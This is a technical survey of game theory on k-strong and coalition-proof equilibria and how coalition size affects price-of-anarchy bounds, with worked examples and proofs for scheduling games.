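# How limited coalitions change the price of anarchy: k-strong equilibria and their efficiency bounds

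## Games, equilibria and the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when its members choose for themselves instead of following a common plan. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed it in 1999. It compares the worst outcome that could persist among self-interested players with the best outcome a central planner could arrange. In many games the loss is very large, sometimes unbounded, and often this is only because players can only change their choices individually. For example, a dozen firms may all prefer a new technical standard but stay with the old one because the first to switch would be alone. The k-strong price of anarchy measures the same loss when groups of up to k players can change their choices together.

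### Players, costs and welfare

A game has n players. Each player i picks a strategy from a given set, and the list of everyone's picks is an outcome, written s. Each outcome gives player i either a cost $c_i(s)$ to minimise or a payoff $p_i(s)$ to maximise. A definite choice is called a pure strategy. Players could also randomise, which is called a mixed strategy, but most work on coalitions uses only pure strategies.

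Comparing outcomes requires a single number for the whole group. When players have costs, this number is the social cost, usually the sum of the players' costs or the largest of them. *Strong price of anarchy* (Andelman, Feldman and Mansour, 2009) uses the sum for a game where players build a network and the maximum for a scheduling game. In the scheduling game, each player owns one job and their cost is the total load on the machine it runs on, so the maximum is the load on the busiest machine. When players have payoffs, the number is the social welfare, most often the sum of payoffs. It can also be something the players don't care about. *Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (Krogmann, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) models households that trade stored electricity for profit, and measures welfare as the amount of surplus energy that reaches a consumer.

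A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no single player can gain by changing strategy alone. A game may have several, of very different quality, which is why there are two ratios:

$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\text{social cost of the worst Nash equilibrium}}{\text{lowest possible social cost}}$$

The price of stability has the best Nash equilibrium in the numerator instead of the worst. For games with payoffs, both ratios divide the highest possible welfare by the equilibrium's welfare, so they are still at least 1 and larger still means worse. Some authors use the inverse, a number between 0 and 1. The price of anarchy for a class of games is the supremum of the ratio over all games in the class, meaning the smallest number that no game's ratio exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number.

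### When a coalition can move

A coalition is a group of players who change their strategies at the same time. An outcome s is a k-strong equilibrium if there is no coalition C of at most k players, and no other outcome t, such that

- $t_i = s_i$ for every player i outside C, and
- $c_i(t) < c_i(s)$ for every player i in C.

For payoffs, the inequality is reversed. Setting k = 1 gives the Nash equilibrium, and setting k = n gives the strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1959. The k-strong price of anarchy and price of stability are the same ratios as before, but use the worst and best k-strong equilibria, respectively, instead of the worst and best Nash equilibria.

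This definition relies on three conventions. The first is that a coalition judges its move assuming that outsiders keep their strategies fixed, and it may make the move however much this harms them.

Second, every member of the coalition must strictly gain. If a coalition could move whenever one member gains and no member loses, some games would have no 2-strong equilibrium. Andelman and colleagues give a scheduling example with two identical machines and three jobs of size 1. In every Nash equilibrium, two jobs share one machine and the third is alone on the other. Suppose the two sharing jobs form a coalition and one of them moves to the other machine. The job that moves still has a load of 2, while the load of the job that stays falls from 2 to 1. The weaker rule allows this deviation, so no Nash equilibrium of the game is 2-strong. The strict rule doesn't allow it, because the job that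 moves gains nothing, so every Nash equilibrium of the game is 2-strong.

The third convention is that deviations are pure. This doesn't restrict a single player, because the expected cost of a mixed strategy is an average over pure ones, so some pure strategy does at least as well. For a coalition, however, a randomised move can benefit every member even when no pure move does. In the three-job example, suppose the two jobs that share a machine each stay with probability 3/4 and cross with probability 1/4, independently. Each then has an expected load of 3/4 × 1.75 + 1/4 × 2.25 = 1.875, which is less than 2, so both gain. Allowing mixed deviations would therefore eliminate many equilibria, which is a large part of why most of the literature rules them out.

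*Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) also requires every member of a deviating coalition to change strategy. This requirement doesn't change the set of k-strong equilibria, because a member who gains without changing strategy can leave the coalition and the rest can make the same move.

### Three players who must all act

Suppose three players each choose to act or to abstain. Each receives 1 if all three act and 0 otherwise. The eight outcomes differ only in how many players act.

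| Players acting | Outcomes of this kind | Payoff to each player | Smallest coalition that gains by moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | none |

The outcome in which all three players abstain is a Nash equilibrium and also a 2-strong equilibrium. If one player starts to act, or two start together, the payoff is still 0, so nobody gains. The outcome is not a 3-strong equilibrium, because if all three start together, each player's payoff rises from 0 to 1.

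The best possible welfare is 3, when everyone acts. For k = 1 and k = 2, the worst equilibrium has welfare 0, so the ratio is 3/0, which Apt and colleagues explicitly treat as infinite. For k = 3, the only equilibrium is the one where everyone acts, and the ratio is 1. Allowing pairs to deviate rules out the three outcomes in which a single player acts, but it doesn't change the worst case.

The price of anarchy can be unbounded even without division by zero. If each player receives a small positive payoff δ < 1, instead of 0, unless all three act, the comparisons between outcomes stay the same. For k = 1 and k = 2, the ratio becomes 3/(3δ) = 1/δ, which is 100 when δ = 0.01 and 1,000 when δ = 0.001. Each of these three-player games has a finite ratio, but no single number bounds all the ratios, so the price of anarchy of the class is unbounded. For k = 3, the price of anarchy is 1 for every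 δ.

The example is artificial, but games with the same structure appear in applied models. In one of the battery games of Krogmann and colleagues, a unit of surplus energy must pass through three household batteries in turn, over four time steps, to reach its buyer. If none of the households trades, neither a single household nor a pair can get the energy through, so the ratio is infinite for k = 1 and k = 2.

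### Larger coalitions leave fewer equilibria

Any coalition of at most k − 1 players is also a coalition of at most k players, so an outcome that withstands all coalitions of size up to k also withstands all those of size up to k − 1. The set of k-strong equilibria is therefore contained in the set of (k − 1)-strong equilibria. In the three-player game, the set shrinks from five outcomes to two and then to one as k increases.

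Within one game, the k-strong price of anarchy therefore cannot rise as k grows while k-strong equilibria exist, because the worst member of a smaller set is never worse than the worst member of a larger set that contains it. Many games have no k-strong equilibrium for larger k, and the ratio is then undefined. For a class of games, if the supremum is taken only over games that still have a k-strong equilibrium, part of an apparent improvement may come from excluding games that had high ratios at smaller k.

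For the best equilibrium the same reasoning points the other way. The best member of a smaller set may be worse, so the price of stability can rise with k. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007), in *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*, construct a case. In their game players choose routes through a network, and all the users of a link split its cost equally. With four players it works as follows:

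- A common route, open to all four, costs slightly more than 1; call it 1 + ε.
- Player 1 also has a private route of cost 1, and player 2 a private route of cost 1/2.
- Players 3 and 4 have a route of cost 1/2 that only the two of them can use.

The cheapest arrangement puts everyone on the common route, where each player pays (1 + ε)/4. No player gains by leaving alone, since player 3, for instance, would have to pay the full 1/2 for the other route. But if players 3 and 4 leave together, they pay 1/4 each and save ε/4 each, so the optimum is a Nash equilibrium but not a 2-strong equilibrium. Player 2 would then pay (1 + ε)/2 on the common route and switches to the private one at 1/2. Player 1, left to pay 1 + ε alone, leaves too, and the total cost becomes 2. This final outcome was already a Nash equilibrium before anyone moved, so the price of anarchy is about 2 for both k = 1 and k =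 2. The price of stability, however, rises from 1 to about 2. With n players, the same construction makes the only strong equilibrium cost roughly log n times the optimum.

The size of the coalition needed to upset an optimum varies considerably. In Max-k-Cut games, the players are the nodes of a graph, and each picks one of k colours, aiming to differ from as many neighbours as possible. Earlier work had proved that no coalition of up to seven players can upset an optimal colouring of an unweighted graph, and there was a conjecture that no larger coalition can either. *Social Optimality Does Not Imply Coalitional Stability in Unweighted Max-k-Cut Games* (2026) refutes the conjecture for every k of three or more.

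### Coordination failure and conflict of interest

An equilibrium can be bad for two different reasons. One is coordination failure, as in the three-player game, where everybody wants the same outcome and the only obstacle is that they cannot move together. A large enough coalition repairs this. In *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) study games in which coordination failure is the only possible source of loss, because all players maximise one shared objective. A k-strong equilibrium in such a game is at least as good as every outcome that differs from it in at most k players' choices. When k = n, this covers every outcome, so every strong equilibrium is optimal.

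The other source is conflict of interest, where reaching the better outcome would make some player worse off. One example is a two-player game with shared costs, in which a common route costs 1 + ε and the private routes cost 1 for player 1 and 1/2 for player 2. Sharing the common route minimizes the total cost, but player 2 would pay (1 + ε)/2, which is slightly more than player 2's private route costs. Both players therefore use their private routes, at a total cost of 3/2. Allowing them to move jointly doesn't help, because player 2 would not agree to share, so the ratio is near 3/2 for both k = 1 and k = 2.

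In *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues (2007) propose interpreting the strong price of anarchy as the loss due to selfishness once poor coordination is removed. On this reading, the k-strong price of anarchy measures the combined effect of selfishness and restricted coordination. Andelman and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about their scheduling game, where the ratio is unbounded for Nash equilibria but bounded for strong ones. They attribute the unbounded ratio to a lack of coordination, since the players are equally selfish in both cases.

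This seems right, except that "selfishness" here includes the players' inability to pay each other. In the two-route game, player 1 would save almost 1/2 by sharing, and player 2 would lose only ε/2. A very small side payment from player 1 would make sharing worthwhile for both, but the definition of a k-strong equilibrium does not allow side payments.

Allowing coalitions can also rule out a bad equilibrium without leaving a better one. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has a cost of 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector has a cost of 0 and the other player a cost of 7. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 5. It is not 2-strong, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Mutual cooperation is not stable either, because each player would gain by defecting alone. The game therefore has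 no 2-strong equilibrium, which should not be counted as an improvement on the ratio of 5.

### Unbounded, finite and constant bounds

For a class of games, the ratio can be unbounded, finite or constant. It is unbounded if it can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed number of players, as in the game with payoff δ. It is finite if it is bounded by a function of the game's size (the number of players or machines, for example), and constant if a single number bounds it for games of every size.

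Bounds of the middle kind usually come in a notation that ignores constant factors. For a ratio g(n) and a comparison function f(n):

- g(n) = O(f(n)) if there is a constant c > 0 with g(n) ≤ c · f(n) for all n. This is a ceiling.
- g(n) = Ω(f(n)) if there is a constant c > 0 with g(n) ≥ c · f(n) for all n. This is a floor.
- g(n) = Θ(f(n)) if both hold, so that g grows exactly as fast as f up to a constant factor.

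In the cost-sharing games of Epstein and colleagues, the price of anarchy is Θ(n) for n players and the strong price of anarchy is Θ(log n). The strong bound is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.5 for a thousand players and 14.4 for a million.

All three kinds can appear in a single family of games. In the games of Apt and colleagues, each node of a graph picks a colour from its own list and earns 1 for every neighbour with the same colour. For Nash equilibria the ratio is unbounded, even on a fixed graph. For k from 2 to n − 1, the worst case over games that have a k-strong equilibrium is at most 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) and falls short of that value by no more than 1. For k = n it is exactly 2. With 101 players, the worst-case ratio is about 200 when coalitions of up to 2 can deviate, about 20 for coalitions of up to 11, and between 3 and 4 for coalitions of up to 51.

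The threshold coalition size can mean either the smallest k at which the ratio for a class stops being unbounded or the smallest k at which it stays below a constant that does not depend on the number of players n. These two values can differ greatly. For these colouring games, the first is 2, but the second grows with n, because k must be at least a fixed fraction of n (k = Ω(n)).

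## Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium (1959 to the 1990s)

Aumann introduced the strong equilibrium in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted 2025) to study games that the same people play repeatedly. He summarised the motive in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960). He called an outcome acceptable if, for every coalition, the players outside it can prevent its members from all getting more. Aumann argued that only an acceptable outcome could be a "steady state" in a long series of plays, because players would drift away from any other.

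To make this precise, he defined the supergame, in which the same game is played infinitely many times and each player's payoff is the average over all plays. His main theorem is that the payoffs of a game's acceptable outcomes are exactly the payoffs of its supergame's strong equilibria.

A two-player game from the 1960 paper shows what repetition adds. Player 1 can stop, which pays 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. Otherwise player 2 chooses who receives 6, and the other gets nothing. Over many plays the two can take turns taking the 6 and average 3 each. If player 2 starts taking it every time, player 1 can stop in every later play, and player 2's average drops to 1. Taking turns is therefore a strong equilibrium of the supergame. Every strong equilibrium of the supergame has an average total of 6, because both players could do better together if the total were lower.

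If the game is played only once and in pure strategies, it has a strong equilibrium in which player 1 stops, because player 2 would keep the 6. No single outcome is better for both players, so the total is 3 when it could be 6. Outsiders' strategies stay fixed in both one-shot games and supergames, but in a supergame a fixed strategy can include a plan to punish. Most work on the price of anarchy applies Aumann's definition to games played once, where no such plan is possible.

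### Efficient, but only weakly

Every strong equilibrium is weakly Pareto efficient, which means that no other outcome makes every player strictly better off. If such an outcome existed, the coalition of all n players would move to it. Therefore, at least one player does at least as well in the strong equilibrium as in the optimum.

In general, the other players have no guarantee. Suppose player 1 alone chooses between two outcomes. The first gives 2 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and the second gives 1 to player 1 and M to player 2. Player 1 picks the first, so it is the only strong equilibrium. Its total is 2, while the total of the second is M + 1. The ratio between the totals grows without bound as M grows, even with two players and coalitions of every size. Any bound on the strong price of anarchy must therefore depend on the structure of a particular class of games.

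Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, describes a game in which coalitions harm the other players. Each of n players picks 0 or 1. If all pick 0, each gets 1. If exactly two pick 1, those two each get 2 and the rest get nothing. Otherwise nobody gets anything. Halpern uses the game to show that a pair can upset the Nash equilibrium in which all pick 0.

With five or more players, that equilibrium is also the optimum, with a total payoff of n. The outcome that replaces it, with exactly two players at 1, is a strong equilibrium because those two already have the highest payoff in the game and anyone who joins them gets nothing. The total payoff is then 4, so with 100 players the strong price of anarchy is 100/4 = 25.

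The ratio is even worse here when coalitions are smaller. When all n players pick 1, everybody gets a payoff of 0, and any smaller group that switches to 0 still gets a payoff of 0. That outcome is therefore (n − 1)-strong, and the ratio is infinite for every k below n. This worst equilibrium survives unless all n players can deviate together, even though a pair is enough to break the best one.

### Deviations that would not last

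Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, considered players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments, so any agreement between them has to be self-enforcing. Such an agreement must be a Nash equilibrium, but this is not sufficient, since a group may find a joint move that benefits all its members. The group's new plan is not binding either, and some of its members may break it in turn. Aumann's definition counts the group's move as an objection whether or not its members would then break the new plan.

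Their remedy is a recursive definition, which builds up from games with one player:

1. In a one-player game, an outcome is coalition-proof if it gives the player the highest possible payoff.
2. In an n-player game, take an outcome s and any coalition S that leaves out at least one player. Hold the outsiders at their strategies in s, which leaves a smaller game among the members of S. The outcome s is self-enforcing if, for every such S, the members' part of s is coalition-proof in the smaller game.
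3. The outcome s is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing outcome gives every player strictly more.

With two players, step 2 tests only one player at a time, so "self-enforcing" just means "Nash equilibrium". The coalition-proof equilibria are then the Nash equilibria for which no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players.

The earlier three-player game, in which each player gets 1 if all three act and 0 otherwise, illustrates the recursion. The outcome where all abstain is self-enforcing because, if one player is held at abstaining, the other two get 0 whatever they do. All three acting is also self-enforcing because each player already has the highest payoff. Since acting gives everyone more, step 3 rejects abstaining. The only coalition-proof equilibrium is therefore the optimum, where all three act, even though all abstaining is 2-strong.

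This argument extends to every finite game in which all players share the same objective. The optimum is self-enforcing, and all players prefer it to any suboptimal outcome, so every coalition-proof equilibrium is optimal.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, prove that the definition is equivalent to a more convenient one. A deviation by a single player is always self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all the group's members. An outcome is coalition-proof exactly when no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. Every strong equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof, because no coalition has any deviation from it, self-enforcing or not, that benefits all its members.

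Greenberg (1989), in *Deriving strong and coalition-proof nash equilibria from an abstract system*, used cooperative game theory to contrast the two concepts. The strong equilibria are the core of an abstract system, meaning its undominated elements. The coalition-proof equilibria come from the system's stable set, whose members do not dominate each other but together dominate everything outside it. An objection therefore has to be stable to rule out a coalition-proof equilibrium, but not to rule out a strong one.

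In the recursion, a member who betrays a deviating coalition may recruit other members of that coalition but nobody outside it, a restriction that looks somewhat arbitrary. If such a member could also team up with an outsider, some deviations that now count as credible would no longer be credible.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Requiring deviations to be credible can leave the loss unlimited. Let M be any number above 1, and let two players have these payoffs, with player 1's first:

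| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | M, M | 0, M + 1 |
| Player 1 defects | M + 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so joint defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Like the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the game has no strong equilibrium.

Joint defection is coalition-proof, however, because the only deviation that benefits both players is joint cooperation, which either player would then abandon. The best total payoff is 2M and the equilibrium total is 2, so the ratio is M. This is the only coalition-proof equilibrium, so M is both the price of anarchy and the price of stability.

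The appropriate concept depends on whether a coalition can enforce its agreements. If two firms can sign an enforceable contract, mutual defection is a poor prediction. If they can only talk, it is a good one, and excluding it from the worst case understates the loss. The k-strong price of anarchy can have the same problem. A k-strong equilibrium is stable whether or not groups can commit, but when they cannot, the ratio may leave out other stable outcomes.

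Aumann's theorem implies that repetition changes the result. In the supergame, permanent cooperation can be a strong equilibrium, because each player can punish a defection by defecting forever. In every strong equilibrium, at least one player averages M or more, since otherwise both would gain by switching to permanent cooperation. The other averages at least 1, which any player can secure by always defecting. The average total is therefore at least M + 1, which is more than half of 2M, so the ratio stays below 2 for every M.

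### Comparison with k-strong equilibria

When k = 1, every coalition-proof equilibrium is k-strong, since it is a Nash equilibrium. When k = n, every k-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof. For k strictly between 1 and n, neither concept implies the other, and there are counterexamples to both implications with only three players.

Suppose three neighbours each decide whether to pay 10 towards a shared service, and each payment gives all three, including the payer, a benefit of 6. Paying costs a neighbour a net 4 whatever the others do, so nobody pays in the only Nash equilibrium. That outcome is coalition-proof, because each member of a group that agreed to pay would gain by backing out. But it is not 2-strong, since two neighbours who both pay gain 12 − 10 = 2 each.

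The reverse failure is the game in which three players must all act, where all abstaining is 2-strong but not coalition-proof.

An outcome that withstands all coalitions of up to n − 1 players (k = n − 1) automatically passes step 2 of the recursive definition. It can fail only at step 3, if some other self-enforcing outcome is better for everyone.

Coalition-proof equilibrium considers deviations by groups of any size, but only credible ones, whereas k-strong equilibrium considers any deviation by a group of at most k players, credible or not. Coalition-proofness can therefore rule out a coordination failure that takes a million players to repair, provided the better outcome is stable. It still allows mutual defection in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, because each player would gain by breaking an agreement to cooperate.

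### Who in the coalition has to gain

Under strong equilibrium, a coalition deviates only if every member gains. Other authors have used looser conditions, which allow more deviations and so leave fewer equilibria. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) compares several of these conditions. The last one below comes from work on distributed computing.

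| A coalition may move if | Name of the equilibrium | What it guarantees when k = n |
|---|---|---|
| every member gains | strong | no outcome is better for everyone |
| some member gains and none loses | strictly strong | no outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody |
| the members' total payoff rises | sum-strong | the highest possible total |
| some member gains, even if others lose | strongly resilient | every player's highest payoff in the game |

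Each condition in the table includes all the deviations allowed by the one above it. The guarantees hold because all n players can move together. Only the last two conditions bound total welfare, and both make the ratio exactly 1. Under strictly strong equilibrium, the ratio is still unbounded in the earlier example of one player choosing for two. When k is below n, none of the four conditions is enough in general to ensure its guarantee. For example, if payoffs stay at 0 unless all three players act, no pair can change anyone's payoff, so all abstaining satisfies all four conditions with k = 2.

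With coalition-proof equilibrium, a looser condition has a less predictable effect, because it admits more deviations and also more betrayals of those deviations. Konishi, Le Breton and Weber (1999), in *On coalition-proof Nash equilibria in common agency games*, study both versions in games where several principals try to influence one agent. A small constructed game shows how much can depend on the choice. Players 1 and 2 each pick A or B, player 3 picks X or Y, and M is above 1:

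- (A, A, X) pays 1 to each player.
- (B, B, Y) pays M to each player.
- (A, A, Y) pays M + 1 to player 1, M to player 2 and 0 to player 3.
- Every other outcome pays 0 to everyone.

The Nash equilibria are (A, A, X) and (B, B, Y). If every member of a deviating coalition must gain, (B, B, Y) is the only coalition-proof equilibrium and the ratio is 1. Suppose instead that a coalition can deviate when at least one member gains and none loses. Players 1 and 2 can then leave (B, B, Y) for (A, A, Y), where player 1 gains and player 2 is no worse off. A joint deviation by all three players from (A, A, X) to (B, B, Y) is therefore not credible, so (A, A, X) becomes the only coalition-proof equilibrium and the ratio rises to M.

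### Resilience in distributed computing

Computer scientists needed similar concepts for protocols run by many machines, some of which may collude. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern proposed one in 2006. One such protocol is secret sharing, in which each participant holds a piece of a secret and the participants must pool their pieces to recover it. *Rational Secret Sharing over an Asynchronous Broadcast Channel with Information Theoretic Security* (2011) defines a protocol as resilient to coalitions of size t if no coordinated deviation by such a coalition benefits any member.

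The last condition in the table suits a network in which one party may secretly control several machines and doesn't care what happens to the rest of them. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, call it strong k-resilience, and use "k-resilience" for the k-strong condition that not all members gain. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) instead uses "t-resilient" for the more demanding condition, and notes that every t-resilient equilibrium is t-strong and that the two coincide at t = 1.

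The computer scientists also considered how a deviation affects the other players, which strong equilibrium does not restrict. An outcome is t-immune if the players who stick to it are no worse off when up to t others deviate. Halpern gives the example of n bargainers who each get 2 if all stay at the table. If anyone leaves, the leavers get 1 and those who stay get 0. When everyone stays, no coalition of any size can gain by deviating, because 2 is the highest payoff in the game. But this outcome is not 1-immune, since one irrational player can reduce all the others to 0 by leaving. An outcome that is both k-resilient and t-immune is called (k, t)-robust.

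The main results in this literature also have a threshold coalition size, but it concerns whether the players can replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves. Abraham and colleagues show that they always can if n > 3k + 3t. With no malicious players (t = 0), this condition requires the colluding group to be smaller than a third of the whole. If the others know the players' payoffs and have a way to punish deviators, n > 2k + 3t is enough. These thresholds are conditions for reproducing an equilibrium and don't measure how good it is.

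### Correlated play and communication

Players who talk before a game can also agree to randomise together, such as by tossing a coin they can all see. Moreno and Wooders argue that such correlated plans belong in any theory of coalitions that communicate. In their main example, three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win 1 each and player 3 loses 2. Otherwise, players 1 and 2 lose 1 each and player 3 wins 2.

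This game has no coalition-proof equilibrium when players randomise independently. If all three toss fair coins, players 1 and 2 each lose 1/2 on average, but they can break even on average by both showing heads. If they always show heads, though, player 3 will show tails. Players 1 and 2 can instead toss one shared coin and both show the result, while player 3 tosses separately. Everyone then averages 0, and no coalition can do better. Correlation therefore gives this game a coalition-proof equilibrium, but it cannot affect efficiency because the payoffs always add up to 0.

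Correlation can also eliminate coalition-proof equilibria. Moreno and Wooders consider two firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for one. If both enter, each loses 2. A lone entrant gains 1 while the other firm loses 1, and if neither enters, both get 0. When each firm independently enters with probability 1/2, each averages −1/2, and this equilibrium is coalition-proof if strategies must be independent. The firms can do better if each first announces "enter" with probability 3/4. If exactly one announces it, that firm enters and the other stays out. Otherwise, each enters with probability 1/2. Each firm then averages −5/16, so the original equilibrium is no longer coalition-proof when the firms can correlate their strategies.

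Whether a plan is coalition-proof also depends on when the players can talk. In the game of chicken, both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does, while a lone yielder gets 2 and the other player 7. Suppose a mediator recommends "both yield" and each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability 1/3, for an average payoff of 5. Players who can renegotiate before hearing their recommendations will prefer to raise the probability of "both yield" to 1/2 and lower the other two to 1/4, which is also stable and averages 5.25. After the recommendations, a player told not to yield expects 7 and has no reason to renegotiate. The first plan is therefore coalition-proof under the definition of Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg, who allow deviations only at this later stage, but not under that of Moreno and Wooders.

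In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better for each player, so joint defection remains the only correlated equilibrium. It is still coalition-proof, with ratio M, and Liu and colleagues show that the game has no strong equilibrium even in correlated strategies.

They propose choosing the least unstable outcome instead, meaning the correlated plan that minimises the largest average gain per member that any coalition could make by deviating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, one such plan has both players cooperate with probability (M − 1)/M and both defect otherwise. A single defector and the pair acting together would then each gain (M − 1)/M per member. Every plan that achieves this minimum has the same total, and the ratio is M²/(M² − M + 1), which is never more than 4/3. The loss is small only because the concept permits some incentive to deviate.

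### Efficiency bounds for coalition-proof equilibria

Very little is known about how inefficient coalition-proof equilibria can be in the games that the price-of-anarchy literature studies. Where a strong equilibrium exists, the inefficiency of the worst coalition-proof equilibrium lies between that of the worst strong equilibrium and that of the worst Nash equilibrium. These bounds are informative only when they are close together. In the scheduling games of Andelman and colleagues, the lower bound is finite but the upper bound is not. They named coalition-proof equilibria as a direction for future work.

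Later general results, such as the condition for bounding the strong price of anarchy in *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013), concern strong equilibria, and there seems to be no counterpart for coalition-proof ones. The difficulty is that a typical proof for strong equilibria relies on at least one member of a coalition not gaining when the coalition moves to its part of the optimum. This may not hold in a coalition-proof equilibrium, which can survive even if every member would gain from the move, provided that some of them would then deviate again.

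The positive results come mostly from economics, and they cover games with special structure:

- *Strategic complementarities.* These are games in which each player wants to do more when others do more. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, also combine coalitions with correlated play. Moreno and Wooders report an earlier result of theirs, from 1994: if every player also benefits when others do more, the largest Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof. It is also the best Nash equilibrium for every player. If all players strictly prefer it to the other Nash equilibria, it is the only coalition-proof one, and the coalition-proof price of anarchy equals the ordinary price of stability.
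- *Menu auctions.* Here bidders name a payment for each action an auctioneer might take. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, show that a refinement of Nash equilibrium always leads to an efficient action. Economists have since counted menu auctions among the applications of coalition-proofness.

Bernheim and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*, applied the concept to oligopoly, entry deterrence, cooperation over a finite horizon and the design of social choice rules. In an oligopoly, customers may benefit when firms cannot sustain a coalition, so the sum of the firms' payoffs is a questionable measure of welfare.

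## Scheduling jobs on machines: the first bounds by coalition size (2006 to 2009)

In their original paper on the price of anarchy, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou studied a game in which users send traffic over parallel links, which is the same as placing jobs on machines. Andelman and colleagues returned to this game in a working paper of April 2006, where they defined the k-strong price of anarchy and applied it to scheduling and one other game.

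Each of the n players places one job on one of m machines. A player's cost is the total load on that machine, as if the machine returned all its results at the same time. The social cost is the makespan, which is the load on the busiest machine. Below, "a job gains" means that its owner gains.

The results depend on how much a job's load can vary between machines:

- On identical machines, a job adds the same load wherever it runs.
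- On related machines, each job has a size and each machine a speed, and the load is the size divided by the speed.
- On unrelated machines, the load can be any number for each pair of job and machine. One server may be good at calculation and another at tasks that need a lot of memory, so neither is faster for every job.

Every scheduling game has a k-strong equilibrium for every k, and at least one of them is optimal, so the price of stability is always 1. Because an equilibrium always exists, the worst case is taken over the same games for every k. Any improvement as k grows therefore comes from ruling out inefficient equilibria, not from excluding games that have no equilibrium.

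### Rotating the jobs

On unrelated machines, the price of anarchy is unbounded. Andelman and colleagues show this with m jobs and m machines, where job i adds a small load ε to machine i and 1 to any other machine. The optimum puts every job on its own machine, which gives a makespan of ε.

If the jobs are rotated by one place, so that job 2 runs on machine 1, job 3 on machine 2 and so on, with job 1 on machine m, every load becomes 1. A job that then moves to its own machine shares it with another job and has a cost of 1 + ε. On any other machine it would have a cost of 2. The rotation is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and its ratio is 1/ε, which is 1,000 when ε = 0.001.

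If a coalition leaves this equilibrium, each member gains only if its load falls below 1, so it must end up alone on its own machine. The job now running there must then leave, so it belongs to the coalition too. That job must also gain, so the same argument applies to it, and repeating the argument brings all m jobs into the coalition.

Therefore, no coalition of fewer than m jobs can disrupt the rotation, so the k-strong price of anarchy is unbounded for every k below m. When all m jobs can move together, the optimum is the only equilibrium left in this game, and the ratio falls from 1/ε to 1.

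With two machines, the example is two jobs that would both gain by swapping places. Chen, Penna and Xu (2017), in *Selfish Jobs with Favorite Machines*, give it as the reason researchers looked for a better measure than the Nash ratio in this game. An alternative to allowing coalitions is to have the jobs choose one after another, each anticipating the later choices. But Chen and Huang (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Multi-Stage Machine Scheduling Games*, list a lower bound for this version that grows in proportion to the number of jobs. Allowing coalitions of every size does better, because the bound then depends only on the number of machines.

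### Coalitions of every size

Andelman and colleagues proved that the strong price of anarchy on m unrelated machines is at most 2m − 1. Their proof is easiest to follow if loads are scaled so that the optimal makespan is 1. A job's fastest machine is the one on which it adds the least load, and that load is the job's minimum load.

No job's cheapest load is above 1, because the optimum runs the job somewhere and no machine there has a load above 1. The cheapest loads of all the jobs add up to at most m, because the m machines together carry at most m in the optimum. The proof then has three steps:

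1. Take any strong equilibrium and sort the machines from busiest to least busy. Start a group C with the busiest machine. Keep adding the next machine in the order as long as some job on a machine in C has its cheapest machine outside C. When this stops, every job in C has its cheapest machine in C.
2. Each machine that joins C has a load at most 1 below that of the machine before it. Otherwise, the job whose cheapest machine was outside C could move there alone, add at most 1 and gain. Since C has at most m machines, its highest and lowest loads differ by at most m − 1.
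3. Suppose every machine in C had a load above m. All the jobs in C could then move to their cheapest machines, which are also in C. The new load on each machine would be at most m, so every job would gain. This is impossible in a strong equilibrium, so some machine in C has a load of at most m. The busiest machine then has a load of at most m + (m − 1) = 2m − 1.

Only the last step uses a coalition. The gaps in step 2 are small because no single job can gain by moving.

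Fiat and colleagues improved the bound to m by also using coalitions to bound the gaps between loads, and by moving jobs to their machines in the optimum rather than to the machines that run them fastest. Let the loads in a strong equilibrium be $L_1 \ge L_2 \ge \dots \ge L_m$. The lowest load, $L_m$, is at most 1, since otherwise all the jobs would gain by moving to the optimum together.

Next, suppose that $L_i$ were greater than $L_{i+1} + 1$ for some i. Let all the jobs on the i busiest machines move to their places in the optimum. Some of them land on one of these i machines. All the old jobs there have made their moves, so the load is at most 1. The others land on a less busy machine, where the load is at most $L_{i+1} + 1$. Both are below $L_i$, so every member gains, which again is impossible. Each load is therefore at most 1 above the next one down, and

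$$L_1 \le L_m + (m - 1) \le m.$$

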